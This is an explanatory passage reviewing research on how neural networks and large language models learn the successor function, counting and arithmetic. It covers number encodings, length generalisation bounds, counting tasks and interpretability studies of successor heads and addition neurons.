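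The output layer reads one digit from each pair of values in the hidden state. It compares the pair with ten fixed directions, 36 degrees apart, that stand for the digits 0 to 9. Adding 1 to 46 turns the second dial to 169.2 degrees, which is closer to the direction for 5 (180 degrees) than to the one for 4 (144 degrees), so a direct reading would give 57 instead of 47. Besides the rotation, the network therefore has to learn to turn the dial back by 3.6 degrees for each unit in the last digit, which brings it to exactly 144. Both steps are the same for all numbers, so every training example helps with every other.

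Zhou and colleagues tested the design mainly on sums. A transformer with about 38 million weights needed 6,400 examples to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal sums, compared with 409,600 for models that split numbers into digits or longer pieces. With enough data, it made no errors on over 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication, while xVal got less than 1% of the decimal sums right. When the dials repeated every 5 units instead of every 10, a 2 looked the same as a 7 and accuracy on decimal addition was 1.5%.

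The encoding also works alongside ordinary text. In the 2026 version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues added a simplified form of it to a pretrained Llama model with about a billion weights and continued training. Accuracy on four-digit addition was 59.0%, compared with 51.4% after the same training without the encoding, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Dials suit addition better than other operations. Kreitner and colleagues prove that no comparable shortcut exists for multiplication, because a network has to recover the digits from the dials, multiply, and encode the result again. Their alternative, BitTokens, gives the network the 64 bits that computers use to store a number in floating-point form. Small models using BitTokens were nearly perfect on comparisons and on single additions, multiplications and divisions, whereas models using dials learned addition but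 struggled with multiplication and division. Hwang, Bae and Lee, in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, keep the dials but give them prime periods, so that a network doing arithmetic modulo a prime only has to pick out the right dial. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) adds trained operators for addition and multiplication to the number embedding, then inserts the embedding and operators, frozen, into a language model.

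### Encodings beyond the trained range

A formula can encode any number, but the network may not be able to use the encoding. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained language models on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. They compared ordinary text with encodings that combined dials, a logarithm for overall size and, for GPT-2, the digits in columns. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

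| Model | Longest numbers in training | Encoding | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | text | 30.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | | built-in | 99.50 | 58.34 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | text | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| | | built-in | 97.69 | 26.65 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | text | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | | built-in | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
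| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | text | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |
| | | built-in | 99.11 | 33.55 | 8.18 |

The encodings helped a good deal just past the trained lengths and very little further out. Barman and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier could read the last digit of the sum from the Llama model's internal state just before the model answered. The classifier was right 84.8% of the time with the built-in encoding, up from 12.7% without it, but the model still failed on longer numbers.

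One possible reason is that some dials hardly move during six-digit training. A number below a million turns the dial with a period of one billion by less than 0.4 degrees, so the network isn't trained to use that dial, but a ten-digit number turns it all the way round. The same problem arises in Marcus's example, where the last binary digit was always 0 in training. BitTokens would have it too if a model were trained only on the numbers from 1 to 100, because the floating-point bit that distinguishes 251 from 250 is 0 for all of them.

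### Losses that penalise distance

Another approach leaves the encoding alone and changes the loss. Under the usual loss, if the answer is 43, a wrong guess of 44 costs as much as a wrong guess of 97. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, added a penalty that grows with distance. One version squares the gap between the right value and the average of the predicted values. A model that gives 42 and 44 half the probability each then pays nothing, because their average is 43. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) lists such false optima as a drawback of this version. The other version averages the distances themselves:

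penalty = Σ *p*(*y*) × |*y* − 43|

Here the same prediction costs 1, and putting everything on 97 costs 54.

With whole-number tokens, this penalty would make the output layer partly reflect numerical order. When the model trains on "41 42", gradient descent raises the scores of numbers whose distance from 42 is below the model's current average, so the score for 43 rises even if 43 is never a right answer in training. But if "42 43" is held out and the input and output embeddings are separate, the input vector for 42 stays untrained under any loss. Tied embeddings would pass some of the order on to the inputs, perhaps enough to place the answer near 43, though a nearly correct answer is of little use in this task.

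When models write numbers in digits, the penalty applies to each digit separately, so a close answer can be penalised more than a distant one. If the right answer is 200, then 199 is penalised more than 300, because its digits are off by 1, 9 and 9, while 300 is off by 1 in a single digit. The method works best where a close answer is nearly as good as the right one. Zausinger and colleagues found that it matched a model with a dedicated numerical output on a regression task, and *HouseholdBench* (2026) reports better numerical predictions of household economic behaviour for about 1% more computation. Zhou and colleagues object to purely numerical outputs in language models because 1996.9999 is an excellent estimate of 1997 but useless as a year in a sentence.

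### Learning the procedure from worked examples

The most successful extension past the training range came from a system that learned from complete workings. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained small agents by gradient descent to do sums on a grid, much as a person works on squared paper. At each step, the agent reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and stays or moves to a neighbouring cell. If *h* is its hidden state and *x* the symbol it has read, then

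- the next hidden state is *A*ₓ*h*
- the scores for what to write are *B*ₓ*h*
- the scores for where to move are *C*ₓ*h*

where each symbol has its own matrices *A*ₓ, *B*ₓ and *C*ₓ, which training adjusts.

The agent needs far more supervision than a list of sums and answers. It trains on a record of what a hand-written program read and wrote at each step, and where the program moved. The agent doesn't see the program's internal state, but Papazov and colleagues gave it a hidden state with as many dimensions as the program had states, which was 20 for decimal addition.

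With this help, an agent with 8,900 weights learned addition from 225 sums of numbers with at most three digits. It made no errors on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, at which point the computer ran out of memory. For decimal multiplication, training on 10,000 examples with up to five digits generalised to 180 digits.

The agent avoids the problem of unused dials because it reads only one cell at a time. A longer number requires more steps but adds no new kind of input. The agent has to learn a finite table of steps, similar to the 20-entry table for n+1.

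Papazov and colleagues justify the extra supervision with a theorem that no method can learn every computable function from inputs and answers alone. The theorem covers all computable functions together, so it doesn't show that addition by itself requires worked examples. An earlier system, the Neural GPU, learned binary addition from about 200,000 sums and answers and could handle 2,000 digits. But it succeeded from only a few random starting points, and even then it failed on some short numbers with very regular digits.

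The tests of the new agents omit an important case of n+1, sums like 999…9 + 1, where a single carry has to travel the whole length of the number. The tests used sums of random numbers, which rarely produce long carries, and sums of repeated-digit numbers, such as 777 + 444, where either every column produces its own carry or none does. The agents would probably get the omitted sums right, since they treat every column alike and the random sums include each of the steps involved.

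## Numbers beyond the range seen in training

A model with one token per number cannot output a number outside its vocabulary. Writing numbers digit by digit removes this limit, but a number beyond the trained range may have an extra digit, in a place the model has never had to fill. The models of Barman and colleagues had trouble with these longer numbers.

Researchers can still run a version of the harder test with whole-number tokens, but they have to teach the model the names of the larger numbers without ever showing it that many items.

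### Reciting numbers and counting things

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) tested whether small networks could count letters in rows longer than those they were trained on. The network read a row of identical letters, "a a a …", and at each letter had to output how many it had read so far. The rows had 50 letters in training and 100 in the test, where only the answers from 51 to 100 were scored. Every number was a single token.

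These rows don't contain the tokens from 51 to 100, so Chang and Bisk added the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 100 to the training data. Transformers learned to recite it perfectly but got 0% of the counts above 50 right.

When reciting, the network receives "50" as input and outputs "51". Each answer depends only on the number before it, so 99 memorised pairs are enough. When counting, the input contains only letters. The network doesn't receive its own earlier answers, so it can't use the memorised pair "50, 51". It has to map the 51st letter to the token "51", and no training example contains that mapping.

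Perfect recitation isn't evidence that a model has learned a rule either, because the sequence includes every pair and the model could have memorised them. Demeter and Downey's LSTM did just as well on the pairs it had trained on.

The same gap exists in much larger models. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 language models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to some length and then collapsed. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 had a limit of 317, although 318 is no harder to write than 317. Asking models to answer in words or in separate digits did not consistently change the limits. In gemini-3.7-flash, 32 of 47 errors past the limit were exactly 100 too low.

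Dai and Fan tested 77 models both with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning did not change the median limit, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They explain that when every item looks the same, a model can't match a note such as "40 so far" to a place in the string.

### Which networks counted past 50

Chang and Bisk also tried starting each row with a number. After "42 a a a", the correct output was 43, 44 and 45. Training rows still had at most 50 letters, but the totals went up to 100, so the network practised with every number token without ever counting more than 50 letters.

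In another task, the network learned to count a helper letter, b, up to 100, but the letter a only up to 50. In modular counting, the count started again after every ten letters. In selective counting, the row mixed up to ten different letters, and the network kept a separate count for each. These counts never went above ten, but the test rows were longer than the training rows.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers beyond the trained range for the best of five runs. S4, Mamba and RWKV-v6 are newer recurrent designs that, unlike older ones, can process a whole text in parallel during training. The recurrent networks have one layer and the transformers have four.

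| Task | Simple RNN | LSTM | S4 | Mamba | RWKV-v6 | Transformer, best position scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper letter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Helper letter, starting from a given number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 100 |
| Starting from a given number | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 7.8 | 29.4 | 98.9 |
| Modular | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Selective | 94.5 | 100 | 59.3 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
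| Selective and modular | 100 | 100 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 83.1 | 98.2 |

The LSTM scored 100% on every task, and its median over the five runs was also 100%. But the tables for recurrent networks don't include the recitation test, so the 0% result applies only to transformers.

The transformer column overstates how well transformers do because it uses different position schemes for different tasks. A transformer processes all tokens in parallel and needs extra information about their order. The rotary scheme, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, scored 98.9% when rows started from a given number, but only 52.5% on selective counting and 11.8% on modular counting. Schemes that add a separate vector for each position did well on those last two tasks but much worse on the first task.

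Unfamiliar positions don't explain these failures. Chang and Bisk numbered the positions from a random starting point in each training row, so training covered all the position numbers used in the test.

Even the rotary transformer's success was fragile. Its accuracy fell to 22.1% when it was trained on 50 letters and tested on 200, and to 11.4% when it was trained on 25 and tested on 200.

More layers helped the newer recurrent networks on some tasks. A four-layer Mamba scored 97.5% when counting from a given number, but only 16.6% on modular counting. Chang and Bisk suspect that the way these networks update their state is too limited. To allow parallel training, the newer networks leave out the non-linear step that older recurrent networks apply at each token.

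### "One more" as a repeated change of state

An LSTM uses the same weights at every step and the same input vector for every letter a, so training it to go from 41 to 42 also adjusts the weights that take it from 42 to 43. In the format with a starting number, 43 is the right answer after "42 a", "41 a a", "40 a a a" and many other rows. The LSTM can get all of these rows right by adding one for each letter.

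A network trained on isolated number pairs reads only one number before it answers, so it never has to repeat a step. LSTMs can learn to add one a hundred times in a row, but Demeter and Downey's data never required their LSTM to apply the same change twice.

Counting without a limit is more demanding. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, worked out the conditions for this in the simplest recurrent network, a single linear unit. The unit multiplies its previous value by *U*, then adds *a* for an opening bracket or *b* for a closing one. Its value should be zero exactly when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

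After "()" the value is *Ua* + *b*, so *b* = −*Ua*. Both "(())" and "()()" must also give zero, and setting their values equal leads to

*b* − *a* = *U*(*b* − *a*)

so either *U* = 1 or *a* = *b*. The second option would require *U* = −1, which gives zero for "((" as well. The unit therefore counts correctly only if *U* is exactly 1 and *b* is exactly −*a*.

Gradient descent gets close to these values but generally doesn't reach them. Suppose *U* is 0.99 and each opening bracket adds 1. The unit's value is 39.5 after 50 opening brackets, 63.4 after 100 and 95.1 after 300, and it always stays below 100. The thousandth bracket raises the value by only about 0.00004.

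In one experiment, El-Naggar and colleagues trained such units on strings of eight brackets to judge whether there were more opening than closing ones. Average accuracy was 96.9% on strings of 20 brackets and 92.7% on strings of 50. The weights came closer to the exact conditions when the training strings were longer. The researchers had earlier found that almost all LSTMs failed on strings of 1,000 brackets. The perfect scores in the table therefore show only that LSTMs can count to 100.

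### A rule from a single example

An LSTM can extend a pattern after training on one example, given the right format. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, trained networks to read a row of a's and write an equally long row of b's. They trained each kind of network 100 times, each time on a single example of the same fixed length, and tested it on rows up to ten letters shorter or longer.

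When the training example had 40 letters, every LSTM without attention wrote the right number of b's at every test length. With 30 letters, 97% did, with 20 only 7% did, and with 10 none did. Transformers and convolutional networks almost always memorised the example and wrote the same number of b's for every input.

A second task, closer to n+1, used a single training example that turned 10 a's into 20 b's. This example is consistent with adding ten, doubling, or always writing 20. Of the LSTMs without attention, 95% added ten at every test length from 7 to 13, so they had learned n+10 from one example. When the example turned 20 a's into 40 b's, 94% of them doubled instead.

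The format made this possible because it represents a number as the length of a row. A row of 41 a's contains the same token as a row of 40, so a larger number requires no untrained vector. The network changes its state in the same way at each a, then writes b's until its state leads it to stop. Training the same network on the single pair "10 20", with each number as one token, would teach it nothing about 11.

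The training method probably helped too. Kharitonov and Chaabouni used dropout, randomly switching off half of the units at each training step, and found that strong dropout can discourage memorisation.

### How long the training examples have to be

Transformers that write numbers in digits face a similar problem, since two different rules can agree on every short number. Suppose one model can carry through any run of 9s and another through at most six. Their answers first differ at 9,999,999, so examples with up to six digits can't show which rule a model has learned.

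Theorists therefore ask how long the training examples must be to guarantee that a model that gets them all right will also get all longer ones right. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first bounds on this length in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They proved that a transformer generalises to longer inputs when its internal behaviour on them can be simulated by its behaviour on the shorter inputs seen in training.

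However, no general formula for the required length exists. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, even for two-layer transformers, as long as they do not round numbers inside attention. The proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as *x* × *y* = *z*. A two-layer transformer can check whether the numbers of x's, y's and z's in a string solve a given set of equations. If we could calculate the required length, we could search all strings up to that length and find out whether the equations have a solution. But mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine this for all such equations.

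Real computers do round numbers, and for transformers that round everywhere, Yang and colleagues found that a bound exists but grows exponentially with the size of the model. For example, a model using 16-bit numbers can check whether a string contains at least 65,536 a's. The right answer for every shorter string is "no", so training data containing only shorter strings fits a model that always answers "no" equally well.

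These are worst cases, and n+1 may be much easier. In practice, transformers often generalise to inputs somewhat longer than those in training, for instance from 50 symbols to 150 or from 40 to 500, before accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues also cite an addition experiment by Nogueira and colleagues. Models with 50 million to 3 billion weights could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, but training on 30-digit numbers led to some success with 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain point, more training examples made little difference.

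Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the length and number of examples trade off. Suppose the training data are *N* random strings of up to *K* symbols, from an alphabet of *s* symbols. Their upper limit on the error for longer strings is proportional to

1 / (*N* × *a*(*K*))

where *a*(*K*) is the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* random trials, each with a 1/*s* chance of success. *C* is a threshold that depends on the models involved. If *K* is below *C*, then *a*(*K*) is zero and the formula guarantees nothing, however many examples there are.

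Above the threshold, slightly longer strings can give the same guarantee with far fewer examples. With two symbols and a threshold of 10, *a*(10) is about 0.001 and *a*(20) is about 0.59, so doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. Henry and colleagues found experimental support for this advantage of longer strings, although the theory describes idealised learners rather than gradient descent.

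### Right calculation, wrong number of steps

A model can learn each step of a procedure and still repeat it the wrong number of times. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found this with a longer calculation from the Collatz sequence than the single steps described earlier. It starts with an odd number n and has two loops:

1. Replace n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even.
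2. Halve the result until it is odd.

For 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second gives 13. The model receives only the 7 and the 13, so it has to infer that the first loop runs three times and the second once.

Charton and Narayanan trained transformers on about 300 million examples with starting numbers up to a trillion, written in bases from 2 to 57. Final accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases such as 24 and 32. Accuracy rose during training in sudden jumps, through nearly the same levels in every base. At each jump, a model learned the numbers with a new combination of loop lengths. It first learned the numbers for which each loop runs once, which make up a quarter of all odd numbers.

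When a calculation needed more repetitions than a model had learned, the model usually used the longest loop it had learned. For 21, the first loop runs once and gives 32, which must be halved five times to reach 1. The base-27 model had learned at most three halvings for numbers of this kind, so under this pattern it would stop at 4. In over 90% of failures, the models did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong loop lengths.

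The test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so the long loops were rare in training rather than absent. When Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more common in training, accuracy changed only moderately in most of the even bases and fell almost to zero in odd bases.

Charton and Narayanan believe that something similar happens when models face inputs of a new length. If so, it could affect n+1 too, because a carry is a loop that runs once for each 9 at the end of the number. A model might be able to turn a 9 into a 0 and pass on the carry, yet stop too early when a number ends in more 9s than it has learned to handle. Charton and Narayanan did not test this.

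### Whether a language model can discover zero

New numbers can also lie below the trained range. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained language models on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, using only the digits 1 to 9 in the questions. They then tested the models on problems with a zero in the question or as the answer, such as 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and 3 − 3 = 0.

None of the models could do this. Pretraining on ordinary English text did not help, and neither did using published models with a billion weights. (Those models had seen zero before, so the researchers gave them new, unfamiliar symbols for all the digits and signs.)

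The symbol 0 did appear in training, at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. But nothing followed it there except the end of the answer, so the model got no practice in using 0 as a quantity. It was also never the first digit of an answer, so training lowered its probability in that position, which is where it must appear to answer 3 − 3. Held-out whole-number tokens have the same two problems.

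Accuracy improved greatly when a few training problems contained a zero. With 64 such problems out of 10,000, the model pretrained on text got over 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. A model without this pretraining needed about twice as many to do equally well. The pretraining text contained almost no digits or arithmetic signs, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that knowledge of language itself helped.

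They also held out each of the other digits in turn. The models did best on digits from the middle of the range and worst on 0 and 9. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. The learned vectors for 4 and 5 resembled the vectors for more digits than those for 0 and 9 did, which suggests that the models could handle a missing digit between ones seen in training but not one at either end of the range. The highest digit may also be hard because adding 1 to it produces a carry.

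## How large pretrained models compute the next number

Large pretrained language models, which learn from vast amounts of text before anyone gives them a specific task, do add one correctly to everyday numbers. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, completes "If this is 1, the next is" with "2". *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer Ministral-3-14B correctly answered at least 5,028 of the 5,050 sums of two whole numbers that come to 99 or less.

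Such scores don't show how the models compute the next number. Demeter and Downey held the pair "42, 43" out of their LSTM's training data, but a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly been trained on that pair many times and could have memorised it. To find out whether the model has a rule, researchers can study the calculation inside it or test it on numbers so long that the answers can't have been in its training data.

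### Attention heads that move to the next item

Gould and colleagues tested the matrix of learned weights that an attention head applies to the vectors it passes on. They took a token such as "Monday", ran its embedding through the model's first block of neurons, multiplied the result by the head's matrix, and converted the product into scores for possible next tokens. If "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day, the head had moved "Monday" forward by one.

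Gould and colleagues repeated this for the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, words such as "first", days, months, their abbreviations, and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion weights.

A head could pass the test without containing a rule, because a matrix of this size has room to store 200 arbitrary successors, much like the coin-toss arrangement described earlier. If the head does follow a rule, the vectors for different tokens should share parts that the rule can act on. Gould and colleagues looked for these parts in the vectors that reach the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B.

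Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a shared set. For most numbers, the direction that mattered most for getting the successor right depended on the last digit. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with the same last digit shared the same most important direction. They call these ten directions "mod 10" features. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February", "second" and "twelve".

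A linear classifier trained only on numerals gave similar results, predicting the correct position modulo 10 for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and letters.

The researchers then edited the features to see whether the head used them. They took the vector for "fifth", subtracted a multiple of the feature for 5 and added the same multiple of the feature for 7. The head then gave "eighth" the highest score, as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. They worked much less often when the new digit was smaller, and they failed for days and letters. The head is biased towards larger numbers, and for 20 to 29 about two-thirds of the edits to a smaller digit gave an answer ten too high. The head therefore uses more information than the last digit.

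In another experiment, Gould and colleagues found a way to split each token's vector into a part for its position and a part for its type of sequence. Combining the position part of "VII" with the sequence part of "Monday" gave "Sunday", although they had used no Roman numerals to find the split. The method failed for I, V and X, which are also letters. The successor head also did not always produce the right next item from the recombined vectors.

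The same head also performs tasks unrelated to counting. Gould and colleagues collected cases from ordinary text where it contributed more than any other head to predicting the right token. It supplied a successor in 43% of them, completed an acronym in 24%, and favoured some later item in a sequence in 19%.

### Whether other models and tasks use the same parts

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models with about a billion active weights each on continuing short runs of days, months, ordinals and numbers. The models were correct in 76–81% of cases. Xu disabled the five heads in each model whose attention pattern best fitted the task. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points in Pythia and 81 in OLMo, but disabling random heads from the same layers also caused average drops of 21 and 58 points. In the third model, OLMoE, accuracy fell by only 2 points,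 and heads that attend to the previous token mattered more.

Xu's result is a reason not to assume that all models continue a sequence in the same way. It does not directly test successor heads, because Xu selected heads by where they attend, while Gould and colleagues selected them by their effect on the output.

A model can also find a later item by ordinary addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though its vectors for the months form a circle, so it could in principle move six steps around the circle instead.

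Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from a month question into an unrelated sum. In over 60% of cases, the model then output the expected total, such as 14, or that total plus 100, and never output a month. For harder questions, such as twenty months after October, the model's internal state often contained the right total, 30, even though the model output the wrong month. Memorised answers to month questions would all be months, so they could not explain these totals.

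The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. The model uses the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Groups of them track the total at different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, like the dials described earlier. The questions included steps of one, so the model presumably finds the month after August in the same way.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three attention heads that count down, tracking how far a sentence is from a requested length. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third just before the end.

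### A single operation that adds one

If a model stores numbers in an orderly way, one fixed operation on its internal state should turn any answer into the next number. Juan and colleagues tested this in Gemma4-12B. They gave it addition and subtraction problems, as text or images, with answers from 0 to 99. For each combination of operation and format, they found 22 directions in the model's internal state that encode the answer. When they copied the state along these directions from one problem to another, the model gave the first problem's answer in 69–86% of cases.

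Let *u*(y) be the average state along these directions for typed additions with the answer y. Juan and colleagues looked for the matrix *G* that minimises

Σ ‖*u*(y + 1) − *G* *u*(y)‖²

where *G* may rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. They fitted *G* to some answers and tested it on others. After lining up the coordinates of the four conditions, they applied the same *G* to all of them. The result was closest to the average state for the right successor in 66.7% of typed additions and 65.0% of pictured ones, and in 70.0% of typed subtractions and 68.3% of pictured ones. Leaving the state unchanged or applying a random rotation hardly ever worked.

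The held-out answers weren't used to fit *G*, but all these numbers had appeared in Gemma's pretraining data. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma's number states are regular enough for one matrix to add one to most of them. It doesn't show that Gemma could learn the successor of a number that was absent from its training data.

The matrix had a weaker effect on the model's output. Juan and colleagues counted a successor as within reach if each of its digits was among the model's five most likely tokens when the earlier digits were correct. Applying *G* raised the share of successors within reach from 0.758 to 0.887. This measure is lenient because Gemma generates one digit at a time and there are only ten digits. Most successors also begin with the same digit as the original answer, which helps explain the high starting value. When the model generated its answer freely, it produced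 the complete successor only 9.5% of the time.

Applying *G* repeatedly made the results progressively less accurate. Juan and colleagues describe *G* as a local regularity in how the model represents numbers, and warn that it is not evidence that the model does arithmetic by adding one over and over.

They also found signs that Gemma works out the whole answer before it starts writing, as it must to carry correctly in a sum such as 39 + 1. Of the 22 directions, 13 have no direct effect on the scores for the digit the model is about to write. The researchers changed the state along these 13 directions to match another number with the same first digit, such as 57 instead of 52. The first digit stayed the same, but the second digit changed to the other number's in 77.6% of cases.

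Models differ in how they represent numbers. The directions that behave most like dials account for 84% of the effect on answers in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

### How much of the arithmetic is memory

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed weights linked to memorisation from OLMo-2 7B and measured which abilities survived. They identified these weights by curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Moving along a direction that stores one passage strongly affects the loss on that passage but hardly affects it on other text, so the direction's curvature is low when averaged over many texts. The average is higher for a direction that the model uses for many texts.

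The researchers split weight matrices in three late layers into components, ranked them by average curvature, and deleted those with the least, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% after it. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score |
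|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and maths problems | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

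Merullo and colleagues explain that the model may have memorised the sums, or may calculate them using directions that few other tasks need. Their edit can't distinguish between these explanations. A mechanism like the 28 neurons in Llama isn't useful in most text, so it would probably have low average curvature even though it works for many different sums.

Other evidence suggests that models use something between a table and a single rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four pretrained models. In one of them, Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to account for most of the arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68,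 these include the right answer, 158, and neurons that respond to other patterns narrow down the choice. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

A model could compute 42 + 1 by combining two partial rules, one favouring answers in the forties and the other favouring answers ending in 3. It would not need to have memorised that sum or learned a single procedure that covers all numbers.

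This account may overlap a good deal with that of Feucht and colleagues. A neuron that tracks the total at period 10 also favours answers with a particular last digit, so it would fit both accounts. But Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of a more complex mechanism, while Feucht and colleagues found the same few neurons involved in several tasks.

Finding a number inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find a requested digit of a number in another base. The models got 99.83% of held-out cases right. A linear readout could recover the intermediate quotient in the standard formula, most clearly at the token that specifies which digit to find.

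To test whether the answer depended on this quotient, Darade and Thorat replaced the information the output received from that token with information from another problem. When the other problem had a different number or base, and therefore a different quotient, the answers did not change. When it asked for a different digit, 99.84% of the answers switched to those of the other problem. So the output did not use the quotient from the place where it was easiest to read. The editing experiments on successor heads and Llama's addition neurons are therefore stronger evidence than classifiers alone.

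### Learning a function from pairs after pretraining

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave a pretrained model a task much like the LSTM's. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on input–output pairs from 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 and x − 11. Each function had a random six-letter name, and the inputs were integers from −99 to 98. The researchers then asked the model what a function did, without giving examples in the question.

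The model could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition. It could also work out the input from the output, although the training pairs only went from input to output. In a separate run, it did well even on functions with large constants, such as x + 883.

The model saw each pair about 13 times on average, so hardly any input was new to it, and it could have produced correct outputs from memory. The definitions are better evidence that it learned a rule, because it had to infer them from many separate pairs.

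A pretrained model might learn the rule, when the LSTM did not, because it can store the rule in fewer bits than a table of answers. A table that gives 198 inputs 198 different answers in arbitrary order takes about 1,200 bits, while picking one constant to add, between −1,000 and 1,000, takes only 11. The LSTM could not save space this way because it would also have had to store the order of the numbers, which GPT-3.5 already had from pretraining.

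Pretrained models can also learn a rule from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then asked them to complete another. The numbers went up to 999, and the answer to the test sum never appeared among the examples, so the models could not copy it. All six learned to add the extra one to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

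Ye and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 9B processes example sums whose given answers are one too high. In each example, the model computes the ordinary answer before it processes the given one. Some attention heads detect the difference, and others carry it over to the new sum. With 16 examples of single-digit sums, the model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the output of six of the heads that carry the difference with their output on ordinary sums, the model went back to ordinary addition in every case. Doing the same with six random heads had little effect.

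Each attention head contributes only part of the extra +1. If the ordinary answer is x, one head raises the score of x + 1, while another raises the scores of all digits above x. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of nine such heads to the model's computation on a prompt that only repeated numbers, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", the combined effect was to add one.

### What the LSTM did not have

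These larger models started with number vectors already shaped by ordinary text, whereas Demeter and Downey's plain LSTM started with random ones. Their training had also included predicting the next item in numbered lists, dates and tables. The mod 10 features suggest that this training partly carries over from one kind of sequence to another, so training on "second, third" may help with "32, 33".

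Human language isn't essential for this, since the transformer of Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich learned to continue a count from synthetic sequences alone.

### Accuracy on long numbers

There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model that adds them correctly can't be recalling the answer. Bie and colleagues asked 2025 models for just the answer. Most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and all became much less accurate on longer numbers unless they could run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with code because it usually calculated the sum in a short Python script.

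Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made the borderline carrying mistakes described earlier, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers, as if one had extra zeros at the end. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which fits how it splits numbers into groups of three digits.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written working, most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but five-digit ones are too hard even for frontier models.

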